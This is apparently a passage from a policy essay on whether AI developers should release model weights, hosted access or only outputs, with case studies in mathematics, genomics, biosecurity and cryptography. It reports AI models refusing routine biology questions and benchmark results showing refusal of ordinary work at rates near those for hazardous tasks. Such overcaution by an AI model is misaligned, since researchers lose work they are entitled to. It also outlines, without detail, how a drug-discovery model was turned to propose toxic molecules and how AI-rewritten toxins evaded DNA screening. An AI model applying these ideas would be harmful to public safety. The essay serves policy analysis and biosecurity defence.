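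Mathematics has since provided a much purer case of output release. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published hundreds of new mathematical results that it said came from "an internal frontier model" (statement reproduced in Marcus, 2026, *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems OpenAI had given the model. The model solved 63% of the 372 completely and special cases of another 27%. Anthropic has also published proofs found by an internal model, including some about cryptography, where a correct result can itself be an information hazard.

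Other mathematicians can check many of these proofs without access to the model. OpenAI translated some of them into Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A small program checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The check is the same whether a person or a machine wrote the proof, and anyone can run it on their own computer, so readers don't have to trust the company.

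Someone still has to confirm that the Lean statement matches the problem mathematicians meant, since a correct proof of a slightly different statement would not solve that problem. Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet done this for OpenAI's results. This check doesn't require the model either, because a mathematician can do it by reading the statement and its definitions, which are usually much shorter than the proof.

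Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) reports that OpenAI had formalised the main results of 300 of its 719 manuscripts, about 42%. The remaining proofs need human readers. Within two days OpenAI had removed three papers over a sign error and revised more than a dozen others. Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal in research mathematics, but publishing so many manuscripts at once leaves other people a lot to check.

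Outsiders learn much less about the model from published proofs than they would from the model itself. Marcus complains that OpenAI disclosed nothing about the model's architecture, training or failure rate, or about the procedure it followed, so nobody can tell whether the model's ability extends beyond mathematics. The figure of 4,000 problems gives a rough success rate of 9%, but readers have to trust OpenAI's account of the failed attempts. The company supplied its prompts for only ten of the proofs.

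The Ukrainian report *Математичні рішення OpenAI не відповідають галузевим стандартам* (Sizov, 2026) says that a group of nine mathematicians who advise AI companies from the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton first asked companies to stop testing hard mathematical problems on proprietary models. They also asked companies to explain how their models reached each result and to formalise proofs that people do not understand. Running a proof checker meets only the request for formalisation, since people can be certain that a theorem is true without understanding why.

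### Checking an output without its model

To check variant scores, researchers have to collect many variants whose effects are known from patients or laboratory experiments and see how often the scores are right. No program can check a score the way Lean checks a proof, and a single patient can't confirm or refute a score of 0.8 because it is a statement about probability.

AlphaMissense's accuracy can vary greatly from gene to gene. Murali, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Genetic variant classification by predicted protein structure*, compared its predictions with tests in zebrafish for 37 variants of the gene *IRF6*. The model rated all 19 harmful variants pathogenic, but it gave the same rating to 15 of the 18 harmless ones. In another gene, *CPA1*, Molotkov and colleagues report that AlphaMissense often rated variants pathogenic because they damaged the protein's main function, although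 losing that function does not cause the disease in question. In both cases, researchers found the errors using published scores and their own experiments.

These errors are easy to overlook because of the labels attached to the scores. AlphaMissense calls some variants "likely pathogenic", a term with a stricter meaning in clinical genetics, and Livesey and colleagues warn that doctors or patients' families may confuse the two meanings. Yana Bromberg, a bioinformatician at Emory University, told *Nature* that her "worst nightmare" was a doctor acting on a prediction that nobody had independently evaluated.

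Even a large clinical test can overstate the model's accuracy. Doctors often treat high frequency in the population as evidence that a variant is benign, and AlphaMissense learned from how common variants are. In the preprint of the guidelines, Livesey, Badonyi and colleagues (2024) point out that such a predictor has in effect already been exposed to many of the benign labels used to test it. To correct for this, testers need a list of the variants used in training, which the weights alone would not provide.

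A predicted protein structure also needs to be checked against evidence from outside the model. In *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023) argue that predictions speed up experiments to determine structures but do not replace them. A biologist who has AlphaFold's weights can run it again and get much the same structure, including any mistakes. To find out whether the structure is right, they need an experiment, which takes the time and money that the prediction was supposed to save.

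| Published output | How outsiders can check it | What the weights would add |
|---|---|---|
| Proof in Lean | Run the checker and read the statement | Nothing about whether the theorem is true |
| Variant score | Compare many scores with clinical or laboratory data | Scores for new inputs, and perhaps an explanation of errors |
| Predicted structure | Determine the structure by experiment | Structures for new inputs, and perhaps an explanation of errors |

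The objection that withheld weights make research irreproducible is therefore weaker for some claims than for others. Readers don't need the model to check that a theorem is true. To check that a set of scores is accurate, they need independent data and the scores themselves, which a complete table provides. They do need the model to see how it handles new inputs, or to look inside it for the cause of an error such as the one in *IRF6*. Molotkov and colleagues say that error is hard to explain partly because large models are hard to interpret, so even the weights might not reveal its cause.

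Readers also need the weights to reproduce the scores exactly. Training is partly random, so anyone who retrains AlphaMissense from the published code will get a slightly different model. Livesey and colleagues call trained weights "crucial for reproducibility and utility" for this reason.

The objection is strongest when a developer publishes neither the weights nor the scores that testers need. *Benchmarking in silico predictors of deep intronic variant pathogenicity* (2026) describes a failed attempt to include GraphyloVar, a new predictor for DNA that does not code for proteins, in a comparison of such tools. GraphyloVar's trained weights were not available, and retraining it would have required several hundred gigabytes of data, as well as genetic records open only to approved researchers.

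Google DeepMind said it withheld AlphaMissense's weights because it was worried about the model's use on other species. The published table covers only human proteins, so it can't be used to check that concern. Independent biosecurity researchers could test it only if the company let them run the model.

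## The case for hosted, vetted and staged access

Hosted access lets people ask about proteins and mutations that no published table covers, while the developer keeps control of the model. Supporters of this middle position accept that developers may misjudge some risks in advance, so they want developers to be able to reverse their decisions about access, which is impossible once the weights are published.

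### GPT-2 in four stages

OpenAI tried staged release with GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. The company worried that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abuse on social media. In February 2019 it published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full version, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November.

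In May OpenAI also published a dataset of text from all four versions, two of which it was still withholding. According to OpenAI's notes, the dataset contains 500,000 samples from each version, plus 250,000 ordinary web documents for comparison. Researchers could use it to train software to distinguish machine-written text from human text, and so prepare for the versions they could not yet run.

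*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how four outside academic groups got closer access to study GPT-2, under a legal agreement, through a secure interface, or both. Cornell researchers asked people how credible they found the model's text. The full version scored 6.91 out of 10 and the next largest 6.72, and this small difference made OpenAI more inclined to publish the full version. A group at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies found that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda.

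At the last stage, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Its staff had watched public forums with a history of spreading disinformation and found some people discussing misuse, but those people showed little technical skill and seemed to be reacting to news coverage. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing. It had also built a detector that caught about 95% of text generated by the full version, but it considered that rate too low to rely on the detector alone.

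In August 2019 OpenAI called staged release combined with sharing models among partners "a key foundation of responsible publication in AI". It later concluded that staged release mainly holds back attackers with low or moderate skills, and that it is hard to weigh harms against benefits before publication. OpenAI had not known when it announced GPT-2 whether other laboratories would soon publish something similar, so it recommended that laboratories tell each other more about their plans. It also wanted a system in which outside researchers are vetted once and can then study several models, because it had negotiated each partnership separately.

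Nine months without visible misuse could mean that staging worked or that GPT-2 was never very dangerous. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, praised OpenAI's intentions in MIT Technology Review but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". OpenAI could not have reversed any stage, because each one put weights online.

### Structured access

Shevlane calls the GPT-2 release selective disclosure, meaning that OpenAI controlled only which files people received. The smaller versions were worse at writing fake news, but they were also worse at everything else, and anyone who downloaded them could modify them. He argues that withholding part of a dual-use technology rarely separates good uses from bad ones, because people either know too little to use it at all or enough to use it however they like. For example, Microsoft researchers worried that their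 chatbot DialoGPT was often offensive, so they published it without the last piece of code needed to produce text. The chatbot didn't work without that code, but users who found a substitute online could run all of it.

Under structured access, the developer decides who may use the model and for what, and prevents users from getting around those rules by altering or copying it. OpenAI used this approach for GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2. It allowed some uses, such as extracting keywords, banned others, such as spam, and considered sensitive ones case by case. Shevlane also counts DeepMind's early release of predicted coronavirus protein structures as structured access, because the model stayed on DeepMind's computers. On that view, releasing only outputs is the most restrictive kind of structured access, since only the developer can query the model.

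Protein designers object that some research requires access to a model's internal workings. Shevlane suggests that a researcher could send the developer an analysis program, and the developer would run it on the model and return the results. Developers could also fine-tune a hosted model for outsiders after vetting the proposed change. These arrangements could recover some of what researchers lose without the weights, but the host has to build and maintain each one, whereas a researcher with the weights can start work right away.

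Structured access also gives developers a lot of power over other people's research. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the access rules, and that publishing weights lets anyone use a model but gives them no say over how others use it. This is a good reply where outside bodies do set the rules. But Google DeepMind grants access to AlphaFold 3's weights at its own discretion, and the possibility of outside rules doesn't help an applicant it refuses.

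### Vetting the users of a biological model

The most detailed plan for biology comes from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that also works on biological threats. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) sorts models into four levels of risk and proposes stricter checks for people who download a model than for people who use it through an API, because the host can monitor API use.

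| Risk level and example | Who may download the model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|
| 1: predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2: general model of protein or DNA sequences, not validated in a laboratory | Identified, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3: designs variants of a virus used in gene therapy | Identified, legitimate users with a reason to use it | Identified, legitimate users |
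| 4: trained on dangerous pathogens and validated with new experimental data | Identified, legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Identified, legitimate users with a reason to use it |

The host identifies a user by checking an email address or phone number and an affiliation with a relevant institution or group. If access also requires a reason, the user might have to show government identification or take a video call, and the host would look for publications or other links to the scientific community. If access is for a specific project, the host would check the plans against grant documents or ask a colleague who knows the work. Companies that make DNA to order often go further when an ordered sequence resembles a pathogen's, and may ask for signed approval from the customer's biosafety officer.

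The level 1 example nearly describes AlphaFold 3, so even a framework written to promote access controls would probably have let Google DeepMind publish that model in full. However, the model's wide range of uses might have moved it up a level.

Hosts can record the number and pattern of each user's queries and ask unusually heavy users for more information. They can also flag requests outside a tool's normal use, such as asking a general design tool for something related to a dangerous pathogen, and contact the user or refuse. Carter and Butchello say many of these methods are underdeveloped. Carter, Wheeler and colleagues (2024), in *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools*, add that safeguards inside a model also depend on managed access, since people who download the model could remove them.

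As advocates of release point out, an amino acid sequence does not show why someone wants it. Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, accept this and propose checking the user instead, much as banks check their customers. A university or company would vouch for its researchers, and the host would compare their activity with their stated purpose. Someone developing influenza vaccines could generate sequences resembling viral proteins and continue after a brief review. The same sequences would prompt a more serious inquiry if they came from a user who had declared research on mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. A person would review the case before suspending anyone, and hosts would share lists of banned users.

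This would catch someone whose behaviour does not match their stated purpose, but a vaccine researcher who intended harm would look much like any other vaccine researcher. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) similarly note in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* that insiders can bypass verification and monitoring. Vetting makes it harder for outsiders to get access and leaves investigators a record if something goes wrong.

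Developers can also offer different functions to different people, as Google DeepMind does with AlphaFold 3. EvolutionaryScale hosts its protein model ESM3 behind an API and publishes only a smaller version for academic research.

*Position: Restricted Release of Advanced Biological Models Safeguards Biosecurity*, a 2025 workshop paper, makes a more general case for limiting high-risk models to trusted researchers and institutions. Its main argument is that only a small community legitimately needs the most advanced biological models, whereas many people can use a general language model. Restricting the biological models would therefore inconvenience few people, while open release would reduce the expertise and resources needed to engineer something harmful. The paper considers government regulation, self-governance by researchers and technical measures such as leaving pathogen sequences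 out of the training data. It supports keeping lower-risk work open.

The claim about a small community is plausible for a model specialised in dangerous viruses, but it does not fit AlphaFold 2, which is useful in many areas of science.

### Trusted access in 2026

OpenAI has since staged a release by adding users instead of publishing larger models. GPT-Rosalind, a language model specialised for life-science research, is available only through OpenAI's services. In April 2026 the company offered it to selected businesses in the United States. The Decoder reports that these businesses had to be doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against abuse, and limit the model to approved users in secure environments. The first customers included Amgen and Moderna, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026).

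By September, eligible organisations anywhere could apply for access, according to OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind*. OpenAI could reverse this expansion if it discovered a problem, which it could not do with the staged release of GPT-2. It approves API access separately from use in its own applications, so an organisation approved to use the model in a chat window can't necessarily build it into other software.

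Businesses pay for GPT-Rosalind, although use during the preview did not count against their existing credits. OpenAI pays for some defensive work through its Rosalind Biodefense programme. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes sponsored access for vetted developers working on outbreak detection, screening of DNA orders and similar projects, and access for selected US government and allied partners. Fourth Eon Biosecurity is testing the model for screening DNA orders. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory intends to use it in a protein-engineering system that screens altered enzymes for treatments and helps characterise emerging threats.

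Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs announced a similar policy in July. Google DeepMind's *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026) says the companies are giving trusted partners access to models and agents for preventing, detecting and responding to outbreaks, including recent systems for designing vaccines. They had formed more than 15 partnerships in a year. Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* reports that under Google's safety framework, this kind of access counts as a "low-risk" restricted release, not a public deployment.

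That label is reasonable if the vetting works, but outsiders have little evidence either way. In their announcements, OpenAI and Google DeepMind name partners and describe safeguards, but do not say how many applicants they rejected or how many users they suspended. A GPT-2-style report at each stage would be more informative.

### Who pays, and who is left out

A company that sells access can recover the cost of hosting, but many biological models come from small academic laboratories. When Carter and Butchello interviewed developers and funders for six case studies, the smaller organisations mentioned fees for cloud computing and for lawyers to write licences. Someone also has to check each new user. Even a simple registration system may be hard to maintain in a laboratory where students and researchers leave every few years. US national laboratories were confident they had the computers,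 lawyers and staff they needed.

Shevlane proposes a shared platform that would host models from many developers, with expert staff to decide who may use them. Carter and Butchello want funders to pay for such platforms and to offer free or cheap computing to developers who manage access properly. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, has committed to a platform for its own tools. Under the framework, few models are expected to need the strictest checks, so most academic developers could avoid the expense. The others would still need funding for every year their models stayed online.

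A shared platform also needs its users' trust. Some of the people Carter and Butchello interviewed thought foreign scientists might find it hard to use a platform run by the US government. One interviewee said some scientists may be reluctant to identify themselves in case their research interests make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation.

Academic careers give researchers another reason to publish everything. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), written by a University of Virginia academic who serves on promotion committees, explains that these committees took years to start valuing open-source software. Most would not give the same credit for a model released under managed access. Many journals and funders also require open data and tools, so a developer who restricts a model may have fewer places to publish.

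Carter and Butchello suggest that platforms could give reviewers full access to code, data and weights. Journals sometimes negotiate access, and *Science* has published a study whose riskier materials are available only to vetted people. These arrangements help an author get a paper accepted, but they don't change what a promotion committee counts. Developers have mostly chosen openness so far. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis which found that 61.5% of the biological tools classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source, and that a tool's potential for misuse did not correlate with how accessible it was.

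Vetting may also exclude legitimate researchers in poorer countries. An institutional email address and a list of publications are harder to supply from a new or poorly funded university than from a famous one. Carter and Butchello's interviewees recommended flexible criteria, human reviewers and free or low-cost access. Feldman and colleagues would let a trusted institution sponsor someone from outside, but would also treat a refusal to sponsor as a sign of risk. This could penalise a scientist who has no contacts at a trusted institution.

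Hosting has one clear advantage for these researchers, who may lack the computers or programming skills to run a downloaded model. Whether they benefit depends on the host's rules. OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* accepts qualified applicants from any country and offers them free API use. However, OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* limits the separate plan for academic laboratories to US universities. A university laboratory in Kenya studying an ordinary genetic disease would apparently need a business agreement instead.

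### Filters that refuse ordinary biology

A host that does not know its users has to rely more on filters, which often block harmless work. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes a small test in September by the researchers Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick. They asked several language models about a routine way of removing human DNA from patient samples to make any microbial DNA easier to read. Anthropic's hosted model Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The older Opus 5 and four open-weight models answered. Quick, a molecular biologist, scored Opus 5's answer at 75% and the open-weight models' answers between 60% and 85%.

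Constantinides and Quick call their test a "single example", and one prompt is very weak evidence of how often any model refuses. With one refusal in one attempt, a standard 95% confidence interval for Opus 5.5's refusal rate on such questions runs from 2.5% to 100%. Constantinides also says that Claude's filters had behaved erratically even within a single release, so the same question might have gone through on another day. Quick both wrote the prompt and marked the answers, and the article does not describe the marking as blind.

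LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* confirms the problem in a larger test. It ran 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it on 107 tasks written by 14 experts, of which 61 were routine and 46 concealed a hazard. The combinations refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. Many refused routine tasks about as often as hazardous ones, or more often. Filters like these slow researchers down while missing much of what they are supposed to stop.

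A refusal rate is a poor measure of safety unless it separates the requests a model should refuse from those it should answer. *RefusalBench* (Brkic, Weidener and Jovanovic) uses sets of three prompts that present the same kind of task at different levels of risk, so testers can see whether a model responds to the danger or just to the subject. Marshall et al. (2026) attribute both excessive refusal and excessive help to safeguards that fail to distinguish the most dangerous information from the rest of biology.

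Vetting could fix part of this. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* presents 542 test prompts, including 249 that a model should refuse to answer for anyone. Another 149 concern dual-use research that a model should discuss with verified researchers but not with the general public. A host that verifies its users can therefore relax its filter only for people with a legitimate need. Researchers who cannot get verified will still face the stricter filter. Constantinides and Quick advise them to keep a backup model. If they choose an open-weight model and run it themselves, no host will see their prompts.

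## The case for withholding some outputs too

Vetting and filters limit who can use a model, but anyone can read an output the developer has already published, without an account, a suitable computer or knowledge of how the model works. The argument for publishing predictions while withholding the weights assumes that the predictions are safer to release than the model. This is probably true of AlphaMissense's scores for human proteins, but some biosecurity researchers think a small number of other outputs are dangerous enough to withhold too.

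### What a published output saves its reader

Someone who downloads a model's weights still has to get the model running, pay for computing time, decide what to ask and work out which answers are worth pursuing. That last step is often the hardest. A model that designs molecules or proteins can produce thousands of candidates in a day, most of which will fail, and only laboratory tests or experienced judgement can find the ones that work.

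Suppose a model proposes 40,000 designs, of which one in 1,000 would work. Someone testing them in random order would need about 1,000 tests to find the first success. If the developer published a shortlist where one in five worked, the same person would need about five. The shortlist contains far less information than the model or even the full list, but it would save a malicious reader more than 99% of the testing.

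An output is most dangerous when it is specific and close to usable. An average score for a whole gene helps an attacker very little, whereas a laboratory-confirmed finding about one change in a virus leaves much less to discover. How close an output is to usable depends on the field, since a reader can test a software flaw on a computer but has to make a predicted molecule in a laboratory.

The decision to withhold an output should also depend on what defenders could do with it. People who run a vulnerable computer system need to know about the flaw to repair it, which can justify publishing even a dangerous result. The case for publishing a list of new poisons is weaker, because a hospital could do very little with it.

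Withholding an output does little to prevent misuse if anyone can download the same model and reproduce the result in an afternoon. It works best when the model is also unavailable, or when the developer has added something the model can't supply, such as laboratory results or an expert's selection.

### Toxic molecules from a drug-discovery model

In 2020 the organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a drug company in North Carolina, to speak about how people might misuse drug-discovery AI. Sean Ekins, the company's chief executive, and Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist there, tested this with their own software. The software normally looks for molecules that might treat a disease and avoids those it predicts to be toxic, but they had it look for toxic ones instead.

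The software proposed 40,000 molecules in less than six hours on a 2015 Mac, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. Some were known chemical weapons, and many others were new molecules that the software predicted would be more toxic than an existing nerve agent. Urbina and Ekins were uncomfortable with this and stopped. They did not use the computer to narrow down the list, or make or test any of the molecules.

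They and two co-authors described the exercise in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2022. The article reported how many molecules the software had proposed, how quickly, and how toxic it predicted them to be. Its charts showed the new molecules only as points and bars, without their structures. Reviewers could see details of the method that readers could not. In *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, a set of slides for a later talk, Ekins recalls that the Swiss laboratory behind the conference approved the text before submission. The journal's editor and reviewers then cut details that the authors had left in. Publication took five months, and the journal released the article by accident before telling the authors.

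The article attracted a lot of attention, including a request for a White House briefing. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) described it as a "wake-up call" for people who use AI to discover drugs.

Other specialists thought the article had shown much less than the headlines suggested. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, told *Scientific American* that past programmes had repeatedly found theoretical possibilities unworkable in practice. She considered it premature to regulate such software before anyone had shown it could readily help produce a weapon. Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, agreed that people could misuse these tools but said everyone in the field already knew it. He argued that no model could reliably predict whether a molecule was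 practical to make, and that toxicity is only one of the properties a weapon needs. He also doubted that anyone wanted new nerve agents when the old ones were lethal enough. Asimov Press's *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions* points out that the same obstacles have kept AI from producing miracle drugs.

These are good reasons to doubt that the exercise brought anyone much closer to a weapon, but they don't justify publishing the molecules. Von Csefalvay notes that existing antidotes would work just as well against a new nerve agent, so doctors would have gained almost nothing from the list, and even a small risk outweighs that benefit.

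Withholding the method probably achieved less. The company had built its software on open-source programs, and von Csefalvay thought a competent specialist could repeat the work in a few hours. So the missing details mainly hindered less skilled people, who would also have had the most trouble making a molecule. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University, another outside expert, thought that generating so many candidates so easily could still speed up a weapons effort. Withholding the list does not address that concern, because it is about access to the software.

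Ekins has since come to doubt his decision to publish. In his slides, he credits publication with getting more people to think about dual-use, but he also asks whether it should have happened at all.

### Repairing DNA screening before publishing

Defenders had much more to gain from a 2023 discovery at Microsoft. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether a customer has requested a gene for a dangerous protein. While preparing a case study for an AI safety workshop, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Bruce Wittmann, an applied scientist there, used AI design tools to rewrite the sequences of known toxins and tested whether screening software would recognise the results. Virtually all the potentially harmful sequences passed, according to The Tech (2025), an MIT student newspaper. The researchers did not make the proteins, so they could not say how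 many would still have been toxic.

At the workshop, the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council advised Horvitz not to distribute the paper. Horvitz's team instead spent ten months working confidentially with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers to develop a fix. They borrowed the approach from computer security, where researchers often keep a newly found flaw secret until users can install a patch. *The Paraphrase Project* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) reports that the updated software was much better at detecting the redesigned proteins most likely to keep their original function. *Science* published the study on 2 October 2025, about two years after the project began.

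A scientist trying to reproduce the study would need the sequences and code, but so would someone trying to evade screening. The team consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts about what to publish. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* says some wanted full transparency so that others could reproduce and extend the work, while others wanted restraint. The team published the main findings and gave the sensitive material to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit that decides who may have it.

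IBBIS sorts the material into tiers, from low-risk summaries through sensitive technical data to the most important software. To request access, a researcher sends IBBIS their name, affiliation and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts checks whether the person is a legitimate scientist and whether the research is relevant. If the committee approves, the researcher signs an agreement suited to the request, including a promise not to disclose the material, and receives the data.

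Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the system permanently, which avoids the maintenance problem that small laboratories face when they host models. IBBIS can also declassify material once the risk has fallen, and another trusted organisation would take over if IBBIS closed. But an approved user could still pass the files on, as with gated downloads of model weights.

Delaying publication did defenders little harm in this case because the team could list most of the people who needed to act. The companies that screen orders and the developers of their software received the repair long before the public heard about the problem. Other researchers lost up to two years in which they might have found better repairs. Attackers could have discovered the flaw in the meantime, since the design tools were open source, but more of them would have known where to look if the team had published earlier.

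The repair does not help with companies that do not screen, and it covers only altered versions of proteins already known to be dangerous. An outside expert told the Science Media Centre that a major remaining challenge was predicting which entirely new proteins might be harmful.

### An attack on encryption that nobody can use yet

Encryption relies on mathematical problems that computers cannot solve in a reasonable time. A large quantum computer could solve some of the problems behind today's systems, so NIST has published standards for replacements, called post-quantum cryptography. Two of these standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

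On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published papers describing a new attack on some lattice problems. It had found the attack using unreleased versions of its model Claude. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, reports that the company saw no real-world risk to today's security. Readers did not have to rely on the company's word, because the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of experts, published its own assessment the same day as the papers. Anthropic had shared the results with several CIRG members two weeks earlier.

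CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that the attack needs a quantum computer and exploits the extra algebraic structure that makes some lattice systems efficient. If the number of structured components stays fixed, the attack's running time grows roughly as *n* raised to a multiple of log *n*, where *n* is the size of each component. Leaving out the constants and using logarithms to base 2, this gives 2^64 steps for *n* = 256 and 2^81 for *n* = 512. If the time were exponential in *n*, doubling *n* would square it, from 2^64 to 2^128. Making the components larger therefore adds much less security than cryptographers had expected.

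The constants are enormous, however. The panel estimates that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against even the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Older attacks need far less computation, and no one is close to being able to run those either. The standards also keep *n* at 256 and gain security by adding components, so the slow growth in the attack's computation with *n* does not directly provide a way to break them.

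Anthropic reported no better attack using ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. Some of its other results strengthen the theory behind them. The panel counted this as meaningful evidence for their security.

CIRG recommended continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources. It advised users to choose the highest security level each application can support, and to design systems that can switch quickly from one method to another. It also wanted standards bodies to approve more alternatives based on different mathematics. On 3 December NIST (2026) said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

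Publishing was a sensible choice here. The attack is specific, but nobody has a machine that could run it. Those who might need to respond include every organisation now choosing a new encryption system. There are far too many to inform privately, and they still have time to choose differently.

A published result can still become more dangerous. CIRG expects people to improve the attack soon, and it used AI models to make the attack more efficient while estimating its cost. Other people can do the same with models they already have, without access to the model that found the attack.

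CIRG also asked AI companies to share what they had tried, which systems had resisted and how much effort they had spent on each. Failed attacks are also outputs, and publishing them might save attackers a little wasted effort, but it gives defenders evidence about which systems to trust.

### Biosecurity Data Levels

Each of these decisions took weeks or months of consultation about a single result. In February 2026 *Science* published a proposal for handling a whole class of biological data by fixed rules. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) set out the details in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*. They worry mainly that someone could train a model on the data, so they sort it into five Biosecurity Data Levels according to what a model could learn from it.

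| Level | Data covered | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The vast majority of biological data | None, though hosts may monitor use |
| 1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, records of use, limits on bulk downloads |
| 2 | Data on how viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive outside a host or escape detection | Verified identity, physical security keys, hidden marks for tracing leaks |
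| 3 | Data on how viruses likely to infect humans spread, cause disease or resist immunity and treatment | Approval of the intended use, work inside a secure environment |
| 4 | Data on changes that make viruses with pandemic potential more dangerous than known natural strains | Screening beforehand and the closest monitoring |

At levels 3 and 4, researchers would work in a trusted research environment. They would send their code to a secure computer that holds the data, and staff would check the results before releasing them. Health researchers in England already study patient records this way, using a system called OpenSAFELY. Shevlane similarly suggests that researchers send an analysis program to a model's host, though in that case the host is protecting the model rather than data.

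The proposal covers some data generated by models. Level 1 includes viral protein structures that a model has predicted from a sequence, so a new database of such predictions would need managed access. AlphaMissense's table of human variants would stay at level 0. The higher levels do not mention predictions, but they are defined by what a model could learn from the data, whatever its source. A table predicting which changes help a virus escape immunity could therefore meet the definition of level 3 or 4, especially if the predictions were accurate enough to train another model. A trusted research environment could also prevent users from taking away the weights of a model trained on the most hazardous data.

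Bloomfield and colleagues would apply the rules only to newly created data, because people have already copied what is public. They want the US Congress to set up an independent Pathogen Data Board to define precisely what the rules cover, including which virus families and how much data. Researchers would classify their data before collecting it, and would have a guaranteed deadline for the official decision and a right of appeal. The rules would apply to private companies as well as scientists with government grants. Other countries would need similar rules, since a dataset published in one country is available in all of them.

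The levels depend on an assumption by Bloomfield and colleagues that a model needs measurements of what viruses do, as well as their sequences, to learn the most dangerous abilities. They acknowledge that several models already predict from sequences alone how well a virus will grow. If that approach keeps improving, level 1 data will be more dangerous than they assume, and the levels will need revising.

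Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, who helped design the levels, says in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that she is less worried about ordinary chatbots than about models trained on biological data. Her group also sees a benefit for people who want open models, since developers would have less reason to withhold a biological model's weights if the data needed to make it dangerous were hard to obtain. Restricting a few datasets might then let scientists share more models, provided the data already public are not enough to make a model dangerous.

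### Whether secrecy slows defenders

Withholding a result can leave people unaware of a weakness they need to repair, and it prevents outside experts from correcting mistakes in the result. Cryptographers take this objection particularly seriously because they trust a system only after many people have tried and failed to break it.

A second set of cryptographic discoveries has tested the objection. On 2 December 2026, three US government offices announced that AI companies had told them of weaknesses in some encryption now in use. The offices said the discoveries did not present an "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that each had found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. In the joint statement, Anthropic (2026) says the weaknesses are unrelated to its lattice papers and do not affect the post-quantum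 standards. The companies restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods.

They also did not say which systems were affected. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, says this left an "information vacuum" that people online filled with increasingly dire speculation. Some feared that banks and much of the internet were days or weeks from being vulnerable. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, argues that carrying out major computer upgrades in a panic is expensive. He wants the government to brief independent cryptographers and let them talk. He also wants the government's spokesperson to be NIST rather than the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency.

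Supporters of withholding reply that defenders often need a fix more than they need to know how an attack works. DNA companies could install better screening software before the public knew why they needed it. A bank can replace its encryption without knowing how to break the old version, and the US government has told organisations what to replace it with. Anthropic and OpenAI say they will finish moving their own systems to new encryption in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. If they published an attack now, criminals might be able to use it long before most organisations had switched.

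This reply justifies keeping the method secret, but it is a less convincing argument for withholding the names of the affected systems. An organisation with hundreds of systems has to decide which to replace first, and knowing where the weakness lies would help. It would also help attackers, who could point their own AI models at the right problem. Independent experts could at least examine the findings in private and say publicly how serious they are, as CIRG did for the lattice attack. People would then have better reason to trust the reassurance than if it came only from the companies and agencies that already know the secret.

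Secrecy also works only for a limited time. Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses separately, so other laboratories may find them too. The companies therefore oppose slowing down legitimate research, and Soghoian agrees that telling AI laboratories to stop would be unwise and ineffective. He adds, citing Reuters, that the NSA has already halted the laboratories' cryptography research.

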